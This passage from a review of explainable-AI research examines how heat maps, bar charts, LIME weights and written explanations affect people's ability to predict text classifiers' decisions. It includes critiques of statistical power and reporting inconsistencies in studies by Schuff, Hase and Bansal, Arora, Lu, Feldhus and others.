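Participants first saw 20 short restaurant reviews in random order, each with the classifier's decision. Half of the decisions were positive. Schuff and colleagues write that half were wrong, but on an ordinary reading only eight of the 20 in their printed list are wrong. Some sentences appeared twice so that participants could notice any inconsistent decisions.

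Participants then guessed the classifier's decisions for 20 test sentences. The noise-free classifier gets ten of these wrong, so a person who judged each review for themselves would score 50%, the same as someone guessing at random. A person could get a perfect score by treating any sentence with a separate "not" as negative and judging the others by their most emotional word, ignoring contractions. The test therefore measures quite well whether people have learned how this classifier differs from a human reader.

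### Measuring the feeling of predictability

After the test, participants rated six statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The average is their perceived predictability, or how well they feel they can predict the system. Two statements are directly about this feeling, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Two are about whether the person has seen enough of the system's behaviour, and two are about whether that behaviour has a pattern and understandable reasons.

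The researchers distinguish these aspects because a system can be hard to predict for different reasons. More examples help if a person has seen too few, but not if the system acts at random. In practice, people answered all six statements so similarly that the researchers recommend using the overall average.

The researchers had tested the statements on another 200 people, who saw an invented system sort coloured shapes into classes A and B. The average rating was 2.0 points higher when the system was consistent and showed many examples than when it was highly inconsistent. So the scale can detect randomness, at least when people have no opinion about the right answer.

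### How many decisions people predicted

The display had no significant effect on the share of correct guesses (F = 1.44, p = 0.24). The appendix gives coefficients instead of averages for each group. Assuming that the software coded the noise levels in its usual way, they work out at approximately these shares:

| Display | Did not use a box | Used a box |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 77% | 79% |
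| Bar chart | 81% | 79% |
| Heat map | 82% | 85% |
| No explanation, medium noise | 62% | – |
| No explanation, high noise | 60% | – |

The differences between groups are more trustworthy than the absolute levels. The same calculation for perceived predictability gives an average of about 4.7, but the paper reports 5.39, so the published figures are inconsistent.

People learned a good deal from the classifier's decisions alone. Their score of 77% means they guessed about 15 out of 20 sentences correctly. A participant who got the ten easy sentences right would also have predicted about half of the classifier's ten errors. The heat map group guessed about one more sentence correctly.

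The box made no significant difference either (p = 0.46), but this comparison is weak. Of the 75 people who had a box, 16 never used it, and the researchers counted them with the people who had no box. The people who used it may have been more interested in the task from the start, so a better score wouldn't necessarily have been due to the box.

### What the null result can exclude

A non-significant result can mean that the displays don't help, or that the study was too small to notice the help they give. Statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size, helps to judge this. For two groups of $n$ people and the usual 5% threshold, the smallest difference that a study detects with 80% probability is approximately

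$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} ,$$

measured in standard deviations. With 50 people per format, the formula gives 0.56, and an exact calculation for a t-test gives 0.57.

The published standard errors suggest that participants' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 12 percentage points. A difference of 0.57 standard deviations is then about 7 points, or between one and two test sentences. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

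Its real power was probably even lower, because the statistical model lets the effect of the display depend on whether people used the box. In a model coded this way, the main test of the display compares only the people who did not use the box, about 30 per format. With groups that small, the smallest reliably detectable difference rises to about 0.74 standard deviations, or 9 points.

Based on the coefficients, heat maps added an estimated 5 points compared with no explanation (95% range about −1 to 11), and bar charts added 4 (−2 to 10). These ranges are evidence against a benefit of three or more sentences out of 20, but they are compatible with a useful gain of one or two, or with no gain at all. A study would need about 90 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

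The researchers' analysis of the guesses may also have hidden some of the benefit. They adjusted for ratings that participants gave after seeing the displays, including how much they trusted the classifier. If a heat map helps people spot the classifier's errors, and they trust the classifier less as a result, comparing only people with equal trust would remove part of the effect the study was meant to measure. Comparing the groups' scores without these adjustments would avoid this.

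### Highlights without a direction

Without the signs, even a perfectly understood display left out information that the prediction test required. With the invented scores from above, the heat map for one of the examples looks roughly like this:

```
I   do   not   like   it   !
         ▓▓▓   ▒▒▒▒
```

A reader who correctly estimates the two scores as 0.6 and 0.4 still can't calculate the decision, because the signs are missing and the sum could be 1.0, 0.2, −0.2 or −1.0. The printed decision shows that the sum was not above zero, which leaves −0.2 and −1.0. Most readers will guess that "like" is favourable and "not" is unfavourable, and here they would be right.

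The guess is harder for "Not bad!". Two strongly coloured words and a negative decision could mean that the classifier adds up separate negative scores for "not" and "bad", or that it treats the phrase as a unit and scores it as negative. A display that used different colours for favourable and unfavourable words would show that "not" counts against the review even here, and readers could then apply this to other sentences.

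The experiment did not test signed scores, so its null result applies to highlights that don't show direction. Signed scores might have helped more, especially with a classifier that typically errs by adding up signs that a person would combine differently.

### Feeling able to predict the classifier

The display affected how predictable the classifier felt to people (F = 3.44, p = 0.03), but not their guesses. The classifier felt more predictable with heat maps than with bar charts (p = 0.010), by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, or a third of the standard deviation between people.

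This result seems to apply only to people who did not use the box. The paper reports one test of heat maps against bar charts and another for people without the box, and both have exactly the same value. The coefficients show how the pattern changes with the box. Each number is the difference from people who saw no explanation and used no box:

| Display | Did not use a box | Used a box |
|---|---|---|
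| No explanation | 0 | +0.16 |
| Bar chart | −0.08 | +0.17 |
| Heat map | +0.22 | +0.06 |

Among people who tried their own sentences, heat maps ranked slightly below bar charts. A few surprising answers from the classifier may have corrected the confidence that the colours had given them. This is a guess, because the researchers don't suggest it and people chose whether to try their own sentences.

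Schuff and colleagues leave open whether heat maps made the classifier feel more predictable or bar charts made it feel less so. The estimates favour the first possibility, since the heat map group differs more from the group without explanations than the bar chart group does, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.06 for heat maps and p = 0.44 for bar charts). In the main text, the researchers report a significant difference between bar charts and no explanation (p = 0.047), which contradicts the 0.44 in their appendix.

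How well people felt they could predict the classifier was almost uncorrelated with how well they actually did (correlation 0.05, p = 0.48). The paper still describes perceived predictability as a predictor of correct guesses, because its effect is significant (p = 0.01) in a statistical model that controls for trust and other ratings.

Trust may explain the discrepancy. Among people with equal trust in the classifier, those who felt able to predict it guessed somewhat better. But people who felt able to predict it also tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to guess worse, which can cancel out the advantage.

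It makes sense that people who trusted the classifier more were worse at guessing its labels, since someone who believes it understands reviews will expect it to label "Not too bad at all!" positive. Heat maps also lowered trust compared with both bar charts (p = 0.005) and no explanation (p = 0.004), which is arguably what a good explanation should do when a classifier makes so many errors.

### Noise that nobody seemed to notice

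Unlike the displays, noise lowered the share of correct guesses but did not significantly affect perceived predictability (p = 0.67). The share fell from about 77% to 62% and 60% at the two noise levels, which did not differ significantly from each other.

People may have understood the noisy classifier just as well, even though they guessed correctly less often. The invented scores for "I do not like it!" add up to −0.2, but medium noise on each of its five words would push the sum above zero about 40% of the time. If the test used these noisy decisions, even someone who knew every score in the dictionary could predict this one only about 60% of the time. The sum for "Not bad!" is far below zero and only two words add noise, so it would end up above zero in only about 1% of cases.

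More surprisingly, people felt just as able to predict a partly random system. The researchers suggest an illusion of explanatory depth, the psychological term for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works. Everyone has an opinion on whether a restaurant review is positive, and participants may have mistaken theirs for knowledge of the classifier. They had no such opinions about the coloured shapes, and in that task their ratings did change with the system's randomness.

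The examples may also have made the noise hard to notice. Even without noise, the classifier called "I do not like it!" negative and "I don't like it!" positive, which looks inconsistent to anyone who hasn't noticed that it mishandles contractions. Participants could confirm that the classifier contradicted itself only by comparing its decisions on repeated sentences, and because the order was random, they had to remember the earlier decision. A stricter test would show the same sentence twice in a row with different decisions. If people still found the system equally predictable, overconfidence would be a much better explanation than failure to notice the noise.

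### Do readers underestimate bars?

The researchers suggest that the within-the-bar bias may explain why bar charts felt less informative than heat maps. When a bar shows an average, people tend to think values inside the bar are more likely than values equally far above its top. The researchers suspect that readers similarly underestimate a word's score when it is shown as a bar, and so form a vaguer idea of how the classifier works. The lower importance ratings for bars in the earlier comparison of displays are consistent with this explanation.

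They therefore recommend filling the rest of each bar with a second colour. Drawn sideways, with the invented scores for "Not bad!", the change looks like this:

```
        plain bars      two-colour bars
       0         1      0         1
Not    ██████           ██████░░░░
bad    ███████          ███████░░░
!                       ░░░░░░░░░░
```

The second colour marks the distance to the maximum. It doesn't show a word's direction, so the proposal would not solve the problem with "not".

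The idea comes from Kang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Bar Graph Averages*, who asked students to estimate the average height of eight bars. The table shows their typical errors as a share of the axis, with a minus sign for estimates that were too small:

| Average height | Plain bars | Two-colour bars |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.2% | +1.4% |
| Medium | −2.0% | −0.7% |
| High | −2.5% | −1.3% |

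The second colour clearly improved estimates for medium bars, but the improvement for high bars was not significant. Estimates for low bars got worse because they moved towards the larger, upper area. In a text explanation where most words have low scores, two-colour bars could therefore make unimportant words seem slightly more important.

The errors are also too small to explain much of why bars received lower ratings in the comparison of displays. An underestimate of 2% of the axis means reading a score of 0.50 as 0.48, a difference of 0.02, while the lower ratings correspond to a change in score of about 0.06. Even this small error may not carry over, because estimating the average of eight bars is a different task from reading one bar.

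Results from other experiments differ on the direction of the error. *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs* (Xiong, Ceja and colleagues, 2019) showed students a set of bars for half a second and found that they remembered the average as too high. *Truth or Square* (2020) found that people remember a bar as closer to a square than it was, so they recall tall bars as too short and wide bars as too tall. If all the bars in a display are equally wide, high scores would then seem lower and very low scores higher. But these participants answered from memory, whereas readers of an explanation can keep looking at it.

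The prediction experiment gives little evidence that bars make people understand the classifier less well. Without the box, people who saw bar charts guessed about as well as people who saw heat maps, and slightly better than those who saw no explanation. The researchers didn't test the two-colour version. A first check would be to ask people to read single scores, including many low ones, from both kinds of bar before using the two-colour version in another prediction test.

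## Other text studies: editing, predicting and rating helpfulness

Schuff's prediction experiment found no significant benefit from heat maps or bar charts, and earlier tests had suggested the same. Since 2020, several groups have asked people to predict a text classifier's output, to change its decision by editing a text, or to guess the label from a few important words. Others have asked readers which explanation they find most helpful. The explanations readers prefer do not always help them predict the classifier's output.

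### Predicting a film review classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The classifier, a small neural network, labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and got about 81% right.

The explanation closest to a heat map was LIME, which uses a weighted sum of words to approximate the classifier's behaviour on slight variations of one text. Participants saw a list of five words with weights, such as 0.15 for "look" and −0.18 for "cynical". Unlike the colours in Schuff's experiments, these weights showed which way each word pushed the decision.

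In the main test, participants studied 16 reviews with the classifier's decisions and then guessed its decisions for 16 or 32 new reviews. They then studied the same 16 reviews with explanations added and guessed again for the new ones. In another test, they saw a review with the classifier's decision and guessed what it would decide for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the classifier's decisions were wrong, so someone who judged the new reviews for themselves would score 50%.

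A screening test checked whether participants understood the procedure and their type of explanation. Two people failed it, and the researchers excluded another who finished extremely quickly.

The table combines both tests and shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, once people had explanations. The last column is for another classifier, which predicted people's income from a table of facts about them.

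| Explanation | What it showed | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | weighted words or facts | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | a condition that makes the decision very likely | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | a similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | small edits that reverse the decision | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | all four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

None of the changes for film reviews is significant. Participants started at about 63%, and the 95% range for LIME runs from −8.6 to 10.6 points, so the study can't rule out either a useful gain or some harm. The 39 completed tests covered ten combinations of data and explanation, or about four per combination. Even LIME's gain on the income data (p = 0.014) would not meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten comparisons.

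Hase and Bansal argue that any improvement must come from the explanations, but no group repeated the test without explanations. Seeing the same examples a second time could have raised scores by itself, and tiredness could have lowered them.

One of their examples shows how a reader can understand the weights and still guess wrong. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but labelled the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. LIME gave all five words it listed, including the three that were changed, weights smaller than 0.04, so a reader had no reason to expect from the list that changing those three would reverse the decision. After seeing explanations of various kinds, participants got only 7 of 13 answers right.

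Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system made its decision. LIME received the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8, although it hardly changed participants' accuracy. In the test with altered reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings therefore gave no clear sign of which explanations had helped.

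### Editing hotel reviews to change the decision

Some of the students said they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they had to guess. A person may also know a few words that sway a classifier without being able to predict its decisions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore had people edit texts as well as guess.

Their classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. One was a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight, and the other was based on BERT, a neural language model. Both were right almost 90% of the time. People get this right only about 60% of the time, so participants could not rely much on their own judgement.

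Participants guessed the classifier's decision for a review, saw the answer and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not alter the reviewer's experience of the hotel. The classifier's confidence changed as they edited, and so did the highlights in the groups that had them. Each person completed 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice reviews. The test reviews had no highlights.

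The 173 Mechanical Turk workers formed seven groups of about 25, including one group per classifier that saw no explanations. Workers had to complete two trial reviews to qualify. The researchers rejected people who guessed within five seconds, skipped the editing or made edits that were ungrammatical or broke the rules. They also paid a bonus for every correct guess and every reversed decision.

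For BERT, the results were as follows, with the drop in confidence in percentage points:

| Shown during practice | Correct guesses | Drop during practice | Drop in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Highlights from a linear copy | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| The same highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

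The linear copy is a simple model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT. It agreed with BERT on 88% of a large set of additional reviews. The word lists contained the 20 words that counted most toward "genuine" in this copy and the 20 that counted most toward "fake".

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit only while the highlights were visible. The group given word lists still did better after the explanations were removed, by an estimated 14.3 points compared with no explanation (95% range 8.7 to 19.9).

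The other lasting benefits are less certain. Arora and colleagues also say that the linear copy's highlights helped on their own, but the estimated gain in the test is 5.0 points, with a range from −0.7 to 10.7. For the linear classifier, they report a significant gain of about 3 points from highlights, but the range in their table is −0.2 to 6.0.

A word list may work better than a heat map because it describes the classifier in general, while a reader of a heat map sees one review and has to work out which of its coloured words will matter in the next. Highlights from a linear copy of the classifier make this easier because a word has the same weight wherever it appears.

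Participants responded to the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions changed a word in the most strongly highlighted fifth, a larger share than in any other group. Random editing would have produced about 20%, although people might have changed some of those words without the highlights. The LIME group still did no better than the group without explanations. Participants had apparently understood which words LIME marked as important, but changing those words affected BERT less than changing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear copy.

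### Guessing the label from the top words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, removed all but the highest-scoring words and asked people to guess the text's label. With the invented scores from the soup review, the two top words would appear like this:

```
Cold  .  .  wonderful  .
```

The researchers recruited 800 people through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. The texts were positive or negative film reviews and news items on four topics. Half the workers saw texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, and the other half saw texts it had mislabelled. The researchers chose the words to display using seven saliency methods and, for comparison, at random. Each display contained 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words. Five people judged each one, and the majority answer counted.

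The attention checks were lenient. The researchers removed workers who finished 100 displays in under two minutes or showed obvious signs of carelessness, such as always answering "I don't know". Someone could spend 1.2 seconds on each display and stay in the study. Members of the researchers' laboratory also repeated 100 displays from each dataset, and their results matched the workers' in 86% of cases for film reviews and 93% for news.

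The table shows how often the majority found the right label for correctly classified texts. The overall score averages the five display sizes, with extra weight on the harder ones.

| Source of the words | Film reviews, 5 words | Film reviews, overall | News, 5 words | News, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74% | 82.3 | 79% | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | 75% | 79.5 | 65% | 72.9 |
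| Attention, all layers | 66% | 78.5 | 73% | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53% | 66.9 | 56% | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52% | 53.5 | 61% | 68.1 |
| Input times gradient | 46% | 52.1 | 61% | 71.5 |
| Random words | 25% | 42.9 | 46% | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30% | 39.0 | 33% | 62.9 |

Random words score below 50% on film reviews because "I don't know" counted as a failure.

These results show which methods select words that reveal the label to a person, but a classifier may rely on other words. LIME came last here, but Lu and colleagues point out that it came first in earlier automated tests, which removed or kept the top words and measured the effect on the classifier. A method that highlighted only obvious words such as "wonderful" would do well with human judges even if the classifier relied on punctuation.

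The correctly classified texts can't distinguish between the two possibilities, because the true label and the classifier's decision are the same. The misclassified texts could have, but the researchers again counted only the true label as correct. When shown five words chosen by integrated gradients, people found the true label for 21 of 100 misclassified film reviews. For the other 79, they may have recognised the classifier's wrong decision, which would mean the explanation worked, or they may have had no idea. For misclassified news, people shown words from the same method found the true topic in 50 of 100 cases, and in those cases the words would have misled anyone trying to predict the classifier's decision.

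People sometimes recognised the label from a smaller set of integrated gradients words but missed it with a larger one. This happened for 28 of the 100 film reviews and 15 of the 100 news items. The researchers suspect that a single word can change what the whole display seems to mean. Chance probably explains some of these reversals, since different people judged the smaller and larger sets.

### Newer prediction tests

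These experiments used classifiers that are now old, and more recent prediction tests often use the answers of large language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied models' explanations of their own answers. People and AI judges saw a yes/no question with a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question. Seeing the model's explanation improved both groups' predictions.

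The gain depended on the related questions and on the judge. A weaker AI judge improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without help. People may also have limited room to improve, since participants in Schuff's experiment already predicted well without an explanation.

A few months later, the same researchers compared single words with whole sentences in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an AI judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Naming the highest-scoring word changed the judge's accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Quoting the highest-scoring sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and the model's own step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. Having another model rewrite the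 top-scoring evidence more fluently added only about 2 points.

The judge was automated, and its input included no colours. Reasoning from the model Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any of these models' answers.

### The same scores as colours or sentences

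*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared written explanations of word-importance scores with heat maps of the same scores. Ten participants with a background in computational linguistics guessed how BERT had classified film reviews and news items. The heat maps used red for words that supported the predicted label and blue for words that counted against it. One kind of written explanation used fixed sentence templates, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other kind from the scores.

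Participants always saw the full text, and no condition showed the text alone. The paper's main text mentions a tutorial but no attention checks.

| | Heat map | Template description | GPT-3.5 description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct guesses | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Film reviews: helpfulness (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| News: correct guesses | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| News: helpfulness (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

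Participants rated the GPT-3.5 descriptions most helpful for both kinds of text, but for news their guesses were two points less accurate with the descriptions than with heat maps. With only ten participants, that gap is too small to show that the descriptions made their guesses worse. Still, the higher ratings for news did not come with better guesses.

The advantage on film reviews may not come from a better explanation of the scores either. The researchers deleted the predicted label and similar words from the GPT-3.5 descriptions, but a remark such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still reveals the label. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in their main test by never explaining the reviews that people had to make predictions about.

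GPT-3.5 also made mistakes. In one description it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", and it left out some of the highest-scoring words it could have included. Participants who rated such a description as easy to understand could not easily tell how well it matched the scores.

### Which displays readers prefer

Highlights might help doctors sort medical research by study type more quickly. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 200 articles each. The interface showed a language model's suggested label and highlighted the words with the highest attention, the model's internal weighting of words. Researchers dispute whether these weights explain a model's decisions.

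The highlights were a coloured background, darker text or a bar under each word, with a plain version for comparison. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words had been. The paper mentions no attention checks.

Background colour averaged between 2.1 and 2.6 for the types of article where the paper gives figures, and bars averaged between 1.6 and 1.8. So the experts preferred colour but didn't find any of the displays very helpful, though they rated the model's probability for its label above 4. The model was right about 97% of the time, so a doctor could usually accept its label without studying the words.

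On a standard workload questionnaire, the experts also reported less mental effort with background colour (37 out of 100) than with bars (49) or plain text (46). They felt least frustrated with plain text, which was closest to the interface they already knew. The differences are uncertain because all 1,000 ratings came from five people, and the analysis as described does not account for differences in how each person rates.

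These results are compatible with Schuff and colleagues' finding that bar charts remove the effect of word length. Carvallo and colleagues put the bars inside the text, under long abstracts, where they may have cluttered the page. They also asked whether the bars were helpful, not how important a word seemed. They did not report whether the display affected how accurately the experts classified articles.

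*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* reports a larger comparison of preferences. The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific. In each of six rounds, participants saw a product review with two explanations of why it was fake or genuine, one that coloured the words and one that gave reasons in everyday language. Each round lasted at least two minutes and included an attention check. The researchers excluded 26 people who failed at least one check, leaving 166.

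They compared the explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The written explanations did better on every measure, averaging 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. Satisfaction and understandability ratings correlated at 0.99, so people probably gave one overall verdict instead of judging each quality separately.

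The two explanations also came from different systems. The highlights showed the scores of a trained fake review classifier. ChatGPT 5.0 wrote the other explanations after making its own decision, following instructions based on interviews about how people recognise fake reviews. For one review, it pointed out that the writer had bought the product both for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. A reader can easily check such a contradiction, but it isn't evidence of what the classifier relied on. The comparison therefore shows that people prefer plausible reasons to coloured words, but not that they prefer a written account of the same information.

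### Varying faithfulness on purpose

When an explanation of a real classifier's decision fails, it is hard to tell whether its scores are wrong or readers can't use them. Baer and colleagues could separate these causes because they had invented the AI's decisions. Their experiment used curves rather than text, but it shows how one study can test both faithfulness and understanding.

They made the heat maps less correct by shifting the highlighted stretch sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that determined the class. Only the position of the colours differed between the four groups.

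| Correct overlap | Correct predictions | People who named the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell clearly between 85% and 70% overlap but hardly at all between 70% and 55%, where it was already close to chance. The researchers could not tell whether reducing overlap from 100% to 85% does any harm, because the estimated loss of 6.6 points has a range from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. No participants saw the curves without a heat map, so it is unclear whether badly placed highlights mislead people or just fail to help.

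People were poor judges of whether the heat maps had helped them. In the two groups with the least correct heat maps, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct ones. Ratings of the explanations rose somewhat with accuracy in that group, but mostly had little relation to accuracy in the others.

Researchers could run a similar test on text, using a classifier whose word scores they know, such as the dictionary-based one in Schuff's experiment. They could move some of the colours to neighbouring words and measure how well people predict the classifier's decisions. The results could be quite different, because readers might notice a bright red comma more easily than a misplaced stretch of curve.

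### Why the results differ

Participants guessed between 78% and 94% of decisions correctly with the displays that Feldhus and colleagues tested on both kinds of text, but 53% to 60% in the editing study by Arora and colleagues. The difference doesn't show that Feldhus and colleagues had better explanations, because their participants could see the explanation of the text they were judging, while those in the editing study had to guess before any highlights appeared. A classifier's decision on a film review is also easy to guess from reading the review, as long as the classifier is right. When BERT had misclassified a review, accuracy with heat maps fell from 91% to 74%.

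Which method looks best also depends on the task. Integrated gradients came first when people had to recognise a label from a few words, but brought no clear lasting benefit when people had to change BERT's decision. Words that mean something to people help with the first task, but changing the decision depends on finding words that influence the classifier.

People must be able to apply what they learn from one example to the next. This may be why LIME seemed to help with income data and not with film reviews. The income data lists the same kinds of facts about every person, such as age or education, whereas an important word in one review may never appear in another.

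Readers' expertise probably matters too. The medical experts already knew how to recognise a clinical trial, so they had little to learn from highlighted words, while crowdworkers had no comparable knowledge of what makes a hotel review look fake to a classifier. But these studies can't show how much expertise matters, because none of them gave experts and lay readers the same task with the same highlights.

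In studies that measured both, people's ratings of a display did not reliably predict how accurate they were when using it. The two comparisons that found the clearest preferences, on medical articles and fake reviews, did not report whether any display improved people's decisions. For fake reviews, a popular explanation could do harm, because people tend to like reasons that match their own ideas of what a fake looks like, and those ideas let them recognise fake hotel reviews only about 60% of the time.
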